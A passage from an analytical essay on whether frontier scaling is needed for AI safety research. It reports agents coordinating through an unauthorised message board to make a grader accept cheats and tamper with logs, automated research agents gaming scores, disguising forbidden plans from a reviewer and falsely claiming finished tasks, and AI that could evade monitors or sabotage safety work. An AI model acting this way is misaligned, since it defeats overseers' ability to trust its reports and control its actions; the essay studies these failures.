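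Vaid also found that an accepted cheat led to more cheating in two open models with only 8 billion parameters each, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. In Llama, Vaid measured an activity pattern that signals permission to cheat, on a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told outright that cheating is allowed). An accepted cheat scored 0.49, and the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the model treats acceptance as permission.

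The small models did not reproduce everything. They gave single replies to a prompt that contained all the files, whereas the larger ones opened files, ran tests and submitted work. Researchers can use a model that runs on one graphics chip, as Vaid did, to study why a model copies a cheat, but they need models that can carry out the tasks themselves to study how cheating spreads through a working organisation of agents.

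### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's hacking incident of July 2026 is the strongest evidence against the view that weaker models are enough for safety research. One of the companies its agents broke into was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Afterwards OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the week from 7 to 13 July.

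About 1,200 agents, each in its own closed environment, had been communicating through an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, writes in a summary under the same title that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole cybersecurity test. They then spent days working together to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

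A small model almost certainly could not have done this, because the agents had to find weaknesses in real systems, share what they learned and pursue a plan for days. Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Capable models also seem to cheat a great deal in more ordinary tests. Højmark and colleagues report that METR detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it tested in June 2026, than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

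But much of what happened at OpenAI combined behaviours that researchers can study separately in weaker models. Much less capable models pursue the grader's approval and copy cheats from one another. The models in the incident were also skilled, persistent and numerous, which made the behaviour dangerous. Because the incident was an accident, there was no comparison group to show which factor mattered most. Researchers could find out without a new model by running older and weaker models in a sealed copy of the same environment, with and without a message board.

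### Safety scores that rise and fall with capability

Single findings can mislead, because researchers choose which ones to pursue. A broader approach is to run many models through many safety tests and see how the scores change as models become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this in *Safetywashing* to find out whether supposed progress in safety was often just progress in capability. By "safetywashing" they mean presenting capability progress as safety progress. For example, a developer might train a larger model, find that it scores higher on a truthfulness test, and advertise the result as a safety achievement.

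They first gave each model a single capability score. They collected results for 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled each test so that its average was 0 and its variance 1. If *z*<sub>ij</sub> is the rescaled result of model *i* on test *j*, the model's capability score is

*c*<sub>i</sub> = *w*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>i1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>i2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>12</sub>*z*<sub>i12</sub>.

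Principal component analysis, a standard technique, finds the weights *w* that spread the models' scores as widely as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, this single score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the test results. Llama-3 70B, for instance, scored 4.58, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

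Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. They arranged all the tests so that a higher score meant safer. The correlation ranges from −1, where the more capable model is always less safe, to 1, where it is always safer. They called anything below 0.40 low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. About half of the safety tests were closely correlated with capability.

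| As capability rises, safety scores | Examples, with correlations |
|---|---|
| improve | Recognising what is ethical (0.82), avoiding common misconceptions (0.81), giving answers that people prefer (0.79) |
| show little relation | Matching confidence to accuracy (0.20), avoiding social stereotypes (0.29), treating groups alike in decisions (0.33), resisting automatically generated attack phrases (−0.28) |
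| get worse | Not flattering users by agreeing with them (−0.67), avoiding ethical violations in text adventure games (−0.53), lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (−0.88) |

A high correlation means that a safety test mostly measures capability, so scaling will probably raise the score without special effort. Ren and colleagues concluded that safety researchers should work on other problems. A low correlation means that something other than capability determines the score, though the test may still be a poor one. A negative correlation means that scaling tends to make the problem worse. The correlation for weapons is negative almost by definition, since the test counts dangerous knowledge as unsafe and more capable models know more.

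More capable models were better at identifying the right thing to do but more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. This contrast matters most for the research argument because, if scaling improves models' knowledge of safety more reliably than their behaviour, developers can't rely on scaling to make models behave safely.

These correlations do not prove that capability changes safety. Companies that can afford a very large model can also afford more safety training, which might account for some of the improvement. The correlations are also little evidence of which models researchers need for their experiments. For example, Ren and colleagues needed weak models as well as strong ones to discover that flattery gets worse with capability.

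Later studies mostly agree that greater capability does not make models safer, but they find less evidence that it makes their behaviour worse. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how readily AI agents take unsafe actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and capability. Its measure of capability was a public ranking based on users' votes. Ren and colleagues had examined the same ranking a year earlier as a test of alignment, and its use for both purposes rather supports their complaint.

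*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, measuring capability with two knowledge tests and safety with fictional scenarios in which the models could blackmail someone or leak information. Among about 20 models released in 2024 and 2025, capability correlated with better performance on customer-service tasks (0.60) but less safe behaviour in the scenarios (−0.44). When the researchers expanded the sample to 40 models, the correlation with safe behaviour shrank to −0.16. They could not rule out the original figure, but the larger sample gives much weaker evidence that more capable models behave less safely.

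Wang and colleagues had already seen a small sample mislead. With seven models, they found an apparent trade-off between recognising harmless activity and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was only 0.02 with 18 models. They also found that models from different developers could have similar capability scores and very different safety scores. A company's training choices seem to have a large effect on safety, and researchers can study those choices by comparing existing models.

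### What a pause would have blocked

If the pause requested in March 2023 had lasted until now, labs could still have trained models no more powerful than GPT-4. Researchers could probably have discovered emergent misalignment, which can occur in a model with 3 billion parameters, and the copying of accepted cheats, which Llama-3.1-8B does. They could also have done most of the work on safety scores. But they would not have had o3's training run or the Hugging Face incident, which provide the best evidence of how reward-seeking grows and what a large group of skilled agents may do.

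Researchers have since learned a good deal about why AI systems misbehave, even from models weaker than GPT-4, which Amodei would compare to bacteria. But they often knew what to look for in small models because somebody had already seen it in a large one. They also used larger models as tools. For example, GPT-4o and Claude wrote much of the bad advice for the emergent misalignment experiments, though GPT-4 could probably have written it too.

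A pause that began today would block much less, because every experiment described here used models that already exist. It would keep researchers from extending the results, for example by testing whether reward-seeking keeps growing in longer training runs, or whether a fix for cheating that spreads between agents works on a stronger swarm. Those answers are most urgent if somebody is about to build such systems, so researchers could wait for them during a pause that everyone observed.

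How much a pause would set back safety research also depends on how a problem changes with capability. Where scaling improves safety, as it seems to with truthfulness, a pause would delay better models, but researchers could still study the ones they have. Where capability makes little difference, they would lose almost nothing. Where scaling makes the problem worse, they would not see its more severe forms, but nobody would be creating those forms either.

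Lack of access has often limited outside researchers more than lack of model capability. Højmark and colleagues needed versions of o3 from before its safety training, which only OpenAI could supply, and METR needed OpenAI's permission to examine the incident on site. If labs kept such versions and gave outside researchers access to them, those researchers could repeat the o3 experiment on dozens of past training runs.

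## AI systems as safety researchers

Safety research would be short of people even if researchers had full access to every existing model. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, says the field has far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them. AI systems could fill the gap by doing the research, but today's models may be too weak for that, even if they are capable enough to be useful to study.

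### The plan and its history

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a typical version of the plan before criticising it:

1. Researchers build AI agents that can do the practical part of alignment research, such as writing code, running experiments and designing tests. They confirm that these agents are not scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal of their own.
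2. People and agents work out how to align a slightly stronger generation of agents, then estimate the chance that the new agents are scheming.
3. If that chance is low enough, the new agents join the workforce and help to align and assess the generation after them.
4. People hand over more of the research in each round, and give up the main responsibility once agents outperform them at every relevant task.

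People have to align only the first AI agents and can start without knowing how to align a superintelligence, as long as each generation is good enough to align a slightly stronger one. But a mistake at any step can spoil all the later ones, because misaligned agents would then be helping to assess their own successors.

OpenAI's 2023 plan to build an automated alignment researcher was of this kind, and the company set up a team called Superalignment to carry it out. Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said that the team's deadline was mid-2027 and that OpenAI had promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that the company broke its promise about computing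 power.

The team's disbanding is weak evidence about whether the plan can work, since nobody in 2024 had a system that could carry it out. It is better evidence that a company may build the stronger systems and then devote fewer resources to safety than it promised.

Other labs continued to pursue the idea. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that Google DeepMind, in its 2025 approach to technical safety, also expects future AI to improve human oversight of AI systems, or even to replace it with automated methods. Leike is a co-author of Anthropic's April study. OpenAI now has a broader goal. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that the company said it was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. Such a system could work on alignment or equally well on making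 models more capable, and the company would decide how to divide its time.

### What automated researchers have achieved

Wen and colleagues gave their agents a problem that resembles one people may face later, when they have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. In the experiment, a weak model with half a billion parameters played the part of the human supervisor. It judged which of two chatbot replies was better and made many mistakes. The task was to train a stronger model, with 4 billion parameters, using only the weak model's judgments. Let *w* be the weak model's accuracy, *c* the accuracy of the strong model when it learns from correct answers, and *s* its accuracy when it learns by the method under test. The score is the share of the gap that the method recovers:

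(*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*).

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming questions, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, it gained half a point, which could have been chance.

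The 0.97 should be discounted somewhat because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test. They also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. Some found the correct answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. On the programming questions, agents ran the code to see whether it worked instead of training a model to judge it.

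In August, a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested agents on ten common problems, including deception, flattery, invented facts and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and write it up before seeing any results. It would then train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip and receive a score.

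Chen and colleagues designed the score to make narrow fixes useless. Each problem had three to five tests, and for each test they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. They combined these fractions by multiplying them and taking the root, so with three tests the score was

(*g*<sub>1</sub> × *g*<sub>2</sub> × *g*<sub>3</sub>)<sup>1/3</sup>.

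A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two tests but none of it on the third therefore scored zero. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents made progress on all ten problems, but the amount varied widely. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the best methods closed 96 percent of the gap for cheating on tasks, 82 percent for deception, 41 percent for power-seeking and 26 percent for flattery. The top method for each problem also beat the untrained model on a test the agents never saw, and the gains held in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The later version drops "reliably" from the title and adds "well-characterized", which fits the results better.

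For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three problems, every human idea either failed to score above zero or damaged the model's other abilities. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The comparison mainly shows that cheap trial and error can beat an expert's single untested idea. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the people received $150.

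The agents did not need expert guidance either, at least on these problems. Chen and colleagues compared 30 new runs that started from the human ideas with 30 runs in which agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well.

The experiment closest to the full plan had a weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet's best attempt used about 2,400 examples and closed 65 percent of the safety gap on an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. That is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet chose its methods using the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on a public index. A plan that ends in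 superintelligence would need the method to work across much larger gaps in capability, or across many small ones.

Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. Most of the agents responsible had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but eight had tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. The true figure could be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 both ran the agents and confirmed the cheating.

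### Why safety research is harder to check

Both studies used problems that a computer could score, but much of safety research can't be scored that way. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. A computer can check a formal proof line by line or run a program's tests, but no such check can establish whether results from an experiment on a small model apply to a superintelligence.

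Bowkis and colleagues argue that this puts alignment research at a disadvantage compared with research on capabilities. Developers can make a model better at mathematics by training it, testing it and trying again, but they can't safely test whether a model would seize power by giving it the chance. Researchers therefore measure other things, such as honesty in invented scenarios, and have to judge how much they can infer from the results about the real danger. People often make such judgments badly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and gave up the idea only after experiments and a better theory forced them to. An alignment researcher with an equally mistaken theory might discover the mistake only after somebody had released a dangerous system.

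A reviewer who judges most proposals correctly can still accept more unsound ones than sound ones, as an invented example shows. Suppose AI agents produce 100 proposals for making a model safe, and 10 of them are sound. A reviewer accepts all 10 but also accepts 20 percent of the 90 unsound ones, which is 18. The reviewer has judged 82 of the 100 proposals correctly, but 18 of the 28 accepted proposals, or 64 percent, are unsound. The next table shows the effect of changing one thing in the example. If the change adds a second reviewer, that reviewer also accepts every sound proposal.

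| Case | Sound proposals accepted | Unsound proposals accepted | Share of accepted proposals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 18 | 64% |
| Second reviewer, with independent mistakes | 10 | 3.6 | 26% |
| Second reviewer, with the same mistakes | 10 | 18 | 64% |
| Half of the proposals are sound | 50 | 10 | 17% |
| Reviewer passes only 2% of unsound proposals | 10 | 1.8 | 15% |

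The best argument for building better agents is that they would produce more sound proposals. But Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to spot than human ones. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so the errors that survive training tend to be those that people do not notice. Agents also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. If better agents doubled the number of sound proposals but also made the unsound ones twice as convincing, the reviewer would accept 20 sound proposals and 32 unsound ones, so 62 percent of the accepted proposals would still be unsound.

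Copies of the same model are also poor at checking one another, because they are likely to share blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues raise a related problem with adding up evidence. Suppose people think a new model is as likely to be misaligned as aligned, and it then passes ten safety studies. An aligned model always passes, while a misaligned one passes each study half the time. If the studies are independent, a misaligned model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so the chance that this model is misaligned falls to about 0.1 percent. But suppose all ten studies rely on the same assumption about how models work, and there is a 10 percent chance that it is false, in which case a misaligned model passes them all. A misaligned model's chance of passing all ten is then 0.9/1,024 + 0.1, or about 0.101, and the chance that this model is misaligned is 0.101/1.101, or about 9 percent. People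 who overlooked the shared assumption would underestimate the danger by a factor of more than 90, even if the studies had no other flaw.

So far, people seem able to check most of what the agents produce. Wen and colleagues say they understood and verified the agents' methods in far less time than they would have needed to invent them. They expect checking to become harder if developers reward agents only for results, because agents could then find methods that work for reasons nobody understands. Even now, agents often misreport their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible programming tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29 percent of the time.

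Researchers have two main ideas for improving the checks. One is to train agents on similar tasks that people can judge, and hope that the skill carries over to tasks people can't judge. The other is to break a hard judgment into easier parts. In a debate, for instance, two AI systems argue about a piece of research until a person has to settle only one narrow point. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing versions of either idea are good enough. Debate, for example, does not yet deal with pieces of evidence that share a hidden assumption.

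They also suggest ways to find out. Researchers could give agents a problem that people solved after the agents' training data ended, and compare the agents' conclusions with the known answer. They could also ask non-experts to judge work that experts can reliably assess, and see which review methods help most. Current models are good enough for these experiments, so a pause would not prevent them. The experiments should arguably come before stronger automated researchers, because otherwise people will have a large amount of new research and no good way to tell which parts to trust.

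### How much AI speeds up AI research

The plan also requires safety research to keep up with capabilities research, which AI may speed up too. The evidence on how much AI has done so is mixed, even within one company. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

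A month later, DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much more impressed. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the same interview, adds that he does not intend to remove human oversight completely, because systems that surpass people could get out of control.

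Both statements could be true. If progress is getting harder, AI might be helping a lot and still only maintaining the old rate. A company can also release models more often without improving them any faster. Kavukcuoglu was promoting Google's products, and a general remark in an interview deserves less weight than a measurement. But the measurement is also limited, because nobody knows how fast DeepMind would have moved without AI.

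*RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 percent before the company released a preview of its programming tool, and that code output per person had risen eightfold by 2026. Researchers also have to decide what to try, wait for training runs and interpret results, so research progress does not necessarily rise in proportion to code output.

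A short calculation shows why this could leave safety research behind. Let *h* be the share of a project's time that requires human judgment, and suppose AI does everything else *k* times faster. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*).

Suppose *k* is 10, and human judgment takes up a fifth of a typical capability project but half of a typical safety project. Capability research then becomes about 3.6 times as fast, and safety research only 1.8 times. Even if AI did its share instantly, safety research would be only twice as fast as before. These shares are invented, but if safety work is harder to check, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, it will probably gain less from AI. Chen and colleagues have a similar worry. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test, but more serious failures may appear only after an agent has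 worked for days.

### Capable enough to help, too weak to take over

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, describes this as a contest between two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI helps developers build still more capable AI. In the other, AI that people can use safely helps them make the next systems safe, judge the risks and hold back development when necessary. He wants the safety loop to either outpace the capability loop or restrain it. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he describes the goal as keeping a developer's most powerful system within the range that people know how to make safe.

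Carlsmith thinks the best time for this work may be a "sweet spot", in which AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Such a range exists only if AI becomes useful for safety before it becomes able to take over. Carlsmith says this is far from certain. A system that understands AI well enough to transform alignment research might also know how to evade its monitors, copy itself to other computers and recruit other systems. Precautions such as better cybersecurity, which AI can help build, can widen the range by raising the capability needed for a takeover.

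The range also has to last long enough for people to use it. If it covers a year of progress at the present pace, and AI triples that pace, labs will pass through it in four months. If they slow to half the present pace, they will have two years. So the more AI speeds up capability research, the stronger the case for slowing down once AI becomes useful for safety.

Even a long stay would achieve little if people could not get good work out of the systems. The work is hard to check, and the systems might deliberately sabotage it. Carlsmith notes that an AI system seeking power would have a reason to do capability research well and safety research badly, because successful safety research would thwart it. Excellent work on other tasks would then not guarantee good work on alignment. Developers also have to spend enough on safety, which OpenAI reportedly failed to do with its Superalignment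 team.

John, a commenter on Carlsmith's essay, objected that capability is not a single quantity, and that a level of capability one developer can handle safely may be too much for another. Carlsmith agreed that his model simplifies both points. They make the range harder to find, because a model could be superb at breaking into computers but mediocre at judging research, and so become dangerous before it was much use. OpenAI's incident in July 2026 suggests a similar imbalance. The company's agents could break into outside companies, while the best automated safety researchers that summer still needed people to supply the tests.

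By this standard, the models of 2026 have probably reached the lower edge of the range for problems that a computer can score, but nobody has shown that they have for work that depends on judgment. People who want stronger automated researchers can fairly say that current ones can't do this work, which is the most important part of the job. They also have to explain how they would recognise good work of this kind, and building a stronger model does not by itself provide a way to do so.

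Carlsmith is optimistic enough about automated alignment research to think that giving up on it now would be foolish. He contrasts his position with that of MIRI's leaders, who as of early 2024 thought that people at their present level of intelligence should not attempt technical alignment at all. They preferred to find ways of making people smarter first, which would probably require a long global pause. Carlsmith also wants restraint, and suggests that it may do the most good inside the sweet spot, when AI can use the extra time. He doesn't think this justifies racing until then. Earlier restraint could give governments and companies practice that makes later restraint easier, and he thinks people are right to distrust anyone who races toward danger while promising to stop at the last second.

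Automated researchers would remain available during a pause inside the range, because existing models would stay in use. Developers could run more of them on the computing power freed from training. But developers would not gain better automated researchers, so the safety loop would slow down too. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents working in parallel could compress months of human research into hours. People would still need months to check the results, and a pause would give them that time.

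## Whether risks from scaling can justify more scaling

Stronger models may well give safety researchers better systems to study and better automated assistants. But critics think it is circular to justify scaling by its benefits to safety research. In their view, today's models are not dangerous enough to need stronger ones as a remedy, and people can avoid the dangers of stronger models by not building them.

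A virologist who created a deadly new virus to develop a vaccine against it would face the same objection. The work might make sense if nature or another laboratory would probably have produced the virus anyway, but otherwise the vaccine would only protect people from a danger that the work itself had created.

Strictly speaking, the research argument is incomplete but not circular. It needs a danger that would exist even if the developer stopped. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if a developer goes on, *r* the chance that somebody else builds the same system if this developer stops, and *d* the chance of catastrophe if they do. Going on is then the safer choice only if

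*p* < *r* × *d*.

Suppose *d* is 20 percent. If somebody else is certain to build the system, continuing is safer than stopping as long as the developer's research lowers the risk at all. If the chance that somebody else builds it is one half, the research has to bring the risk below 10 percent, and if the chance is one tenth, below 2 percent. If nobody else would build it, no amount of research makes continuing safer than stopping.

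The objection leaves out one danger, from models already in circulation. Some of these are open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer can never withdraw such a model after releasing it, and that users can remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring. People might need stronger models to defend themselves against these. They might also want advanced AI to protect them from dangers unrelated to AI, such as pandemics. Either claim could complete the research argument, but most people who make that argument rely on a claim about rivals instead.

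### Others will build it anyway

Amodei appeals to the threat from rivals when he writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. His claim is about who builds it first rather than how fast, and he denies that Anthropic's strategy is to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He argues that a leading company can pull its competitors towards safer practices, for example when job candidates choose Anthropic and tell the companies they turned down why. He also admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

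For a single company, *r* is close to 1. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a general index of capability, behind another Anthropic model and an OpenAI model, which shared first place (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If any one of these companies had stopped, the other two would have continued from almost the same point. But this also weakens each company's case for continuing, because if competitors will soon have equally strong models, researchers can study those, provided the competitors give them access.

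For the United States as a whole, the answer depends on how far behind China is. Nobody outside the labs can measure this exactly, because companies keep their newest models private. The lag of open-weight models is a reasonable proxy, since several leading Chinese developers release their weights. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open one. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, because no better open model had been released in the meantime. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the measure reflects differences between companies as well as countries.

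Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so Raschka's figure may understate the lag.

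Hacking ability also seems to spread more slowly than general ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a lag of 6 to 7 months for the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in October. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a lag of 4 to 7 months in the summer, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

A rival this close could probably build dangerous systems without much delay, but it may be keeping up partly by using the leader's work. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. To stay only months behind with so much less hardware, Chinese developers must be very efficient, learn a lot from the leaders, or rent chips abroad. The Decoder suggests that distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs,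 may help explain why Kimi K3 did much worse than American models on offensive cyber tasks in a joint test by the British and American governments.

Followers that learn from the leader slow down when the leader stops. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and at first gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's knowledge. If the leader halts, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, which Gan treats as the time available for responding to a rival. The scenario is illustrative, and Gan assumed the 12 months and calculated the 81 percent from it. The numbers therefore illustrate how copying could matter but don't measure how much it does.

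Restraint can also change what a rival wants to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how supporters of an AI race see the choice facing two countries. The table gives one country's payoffs, and only their ranking matters.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 | 2 |

Each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and restraint by one side achieves nothing. But suppose that racing also carries risks that lower the racing country's payoff by 1.5 points. Its payoff from racing then falls from 4 to 2.5 if the rival holds back, and from 2 to 0.5 if the rival races. Each country's best choice is now to do whatever its rival does, so a credible sign of restraint could persuade the rival to hold back too, while declaring a race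 would persuade it to race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the risks are at least this serious. Even if developers solve alignment, whoever controls AGI might use it to dominate everyone else, and a country that expected to lose the race might start a war to prevent that. They conclude that racing might make sense for a country if its rival were certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and think a country can influence its rival's choice. In 2025 they did not believe a race to AGI had begun.

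The rival premise is probably weakest on how China would respond if the United States slowed down. The lag figures show that China could build frontier systems soon after the United States does, but not whether it would use a US slowdown to overtake or would slow down as well. A short, conditional slowdown would be a better way to find out than a permanent pause by one country, because it would risk only part of the lead.

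Even if a rival is certain to continue scaling, that is not enough to justify scaling for the sake of safety research, because research done in one country also has to make the rival's systems safer. Publishing the research may be enough if the rival wants safe systems and the methods work on its models. If the rival ignores the research, the leader has to use its own systems to defend against the rival's.

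### Defenders need stronger models than attackers

Cybersecurity is the best place to test whether defenders need the strongest models, since attackers and defenders both already use AI. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy with a commercial interest in the subject, calls on the United States to achieve lasting "cyber overmatch". AISI claims more narrowly that defenders have time to prepare because open models lag behind closed ones. Defenders can use the best closed models to find weaknesses before attackers have anything equally good.

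In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published evidence that points to a different remedy. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen these attacks increase since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses. The NCSC judged that established good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

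Existing models can help an organisation find and change an old password it has left in a public file, so it does not need a superhuman model to protect it. The resold access also weakens the defence premise, because a stronger model built for defenders may reach attackers too.

Defenders also find it harder than attackers do to use a strong model. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September the NCSC's Dave Chismon explained that it is easy to check whether an attacker's program has succeeded, because it either breaks in or fails. Defenders often have no such signal. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, whereas a bad repair can shut down the company it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. A more capable model might make fewer bad repairs, but that would not settle who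 is responsible for them.

Finding flaws faster can even help attackers if fixes reach users slowly. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model reverse-engineered the fixes and produced working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Delivering updates sooner would close this gap without a stronger model.

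The NCSC's November finding may not hold for long, however, because it describes attackers whose models were months behind the frontier. On 1 December the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It was responding to a new AISI test, Zero Energy, which simulates a company network that follows many good security practices and has no deliberately planted way in. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 attempts it finished. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

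The test had no security team to respond, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thought the latest models might be able to compromise some British company networks, especially poorly protected ones. It expected open models to reach similar ability during 2027.

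This strengthens the case for giving defenders early access to the strongest existing models much more than the case for training stronger ones. If every developer paused, open models could catch up with today's frontier but could not go far beyond it, though attackers might still get more out of them with better tools. Defenders would know roughly what to expect and could spend the time on repairs. They would need models beyond today's frontier mainly if somebody else kept scaling, so the defence premise depends on the rival premise. If the leaders keep scaling, defenders may stay months ahead, but attackers will also have stronger models each year.

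### Dangers that exist without AI

A pandemic could kill 100 million people whether or not anyone builds another AI model. If more capable AI would make such a disaster much less likely, developers could accept some added risk from AI and still make people safer overall. This argument avoids the circularity objection because the danger does not come from scaling.

The strength of the argument that pausing AI would prolong other risks depends on the size of those risks, the share that advanced AI would remove, and the length of the pause. If other catastrophes have a chance *b* of happening each year and AI would remove a share *f* of that risk, a pause of *t* years adds roughly *b* × *f* × *t* to the chance of such a catastrophe.

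Alexander's estimate of the dangers of a century without AI gives a fairly high *b*. Rounded down to 50 percent and spread evenly over the century, it comes to about 0.7 percent a year. Even if advanced AI immediately removed all of this risk, a one-year pause would add only about 0.7 percentage points of risk. If an AI catastrophe would be equally bad, the pause would offset this by lowering Alexander's 20 percent risk from AI to 19.3 percent. Over a century of waiting, however, the risk from everything else would exceed the risk from AI.

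A short pause would probably do even less harm than that, because researchers could keep using existing models to develop vaccines or detect outbreaks. More capable models may also increase the danger, since they tend to know more about biological weapons.

To support the premise, researchers could give scientists either an older or a newer model and compare how quickly each group designs a vaccine that works in the laboratory. They would also need to show that faster design saves lives, which it may not do if clinical trials, factories or funding cause most of the delay. Finally, they would need a separate comparison to show that the newer model helps people who prevent outbreaks more than people who want to cause one. Cybersecurity gives some reason for caution on this last point, since organisations often fail to fix known vulnerabilities.

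### Building eventually, first, or as fast as possible

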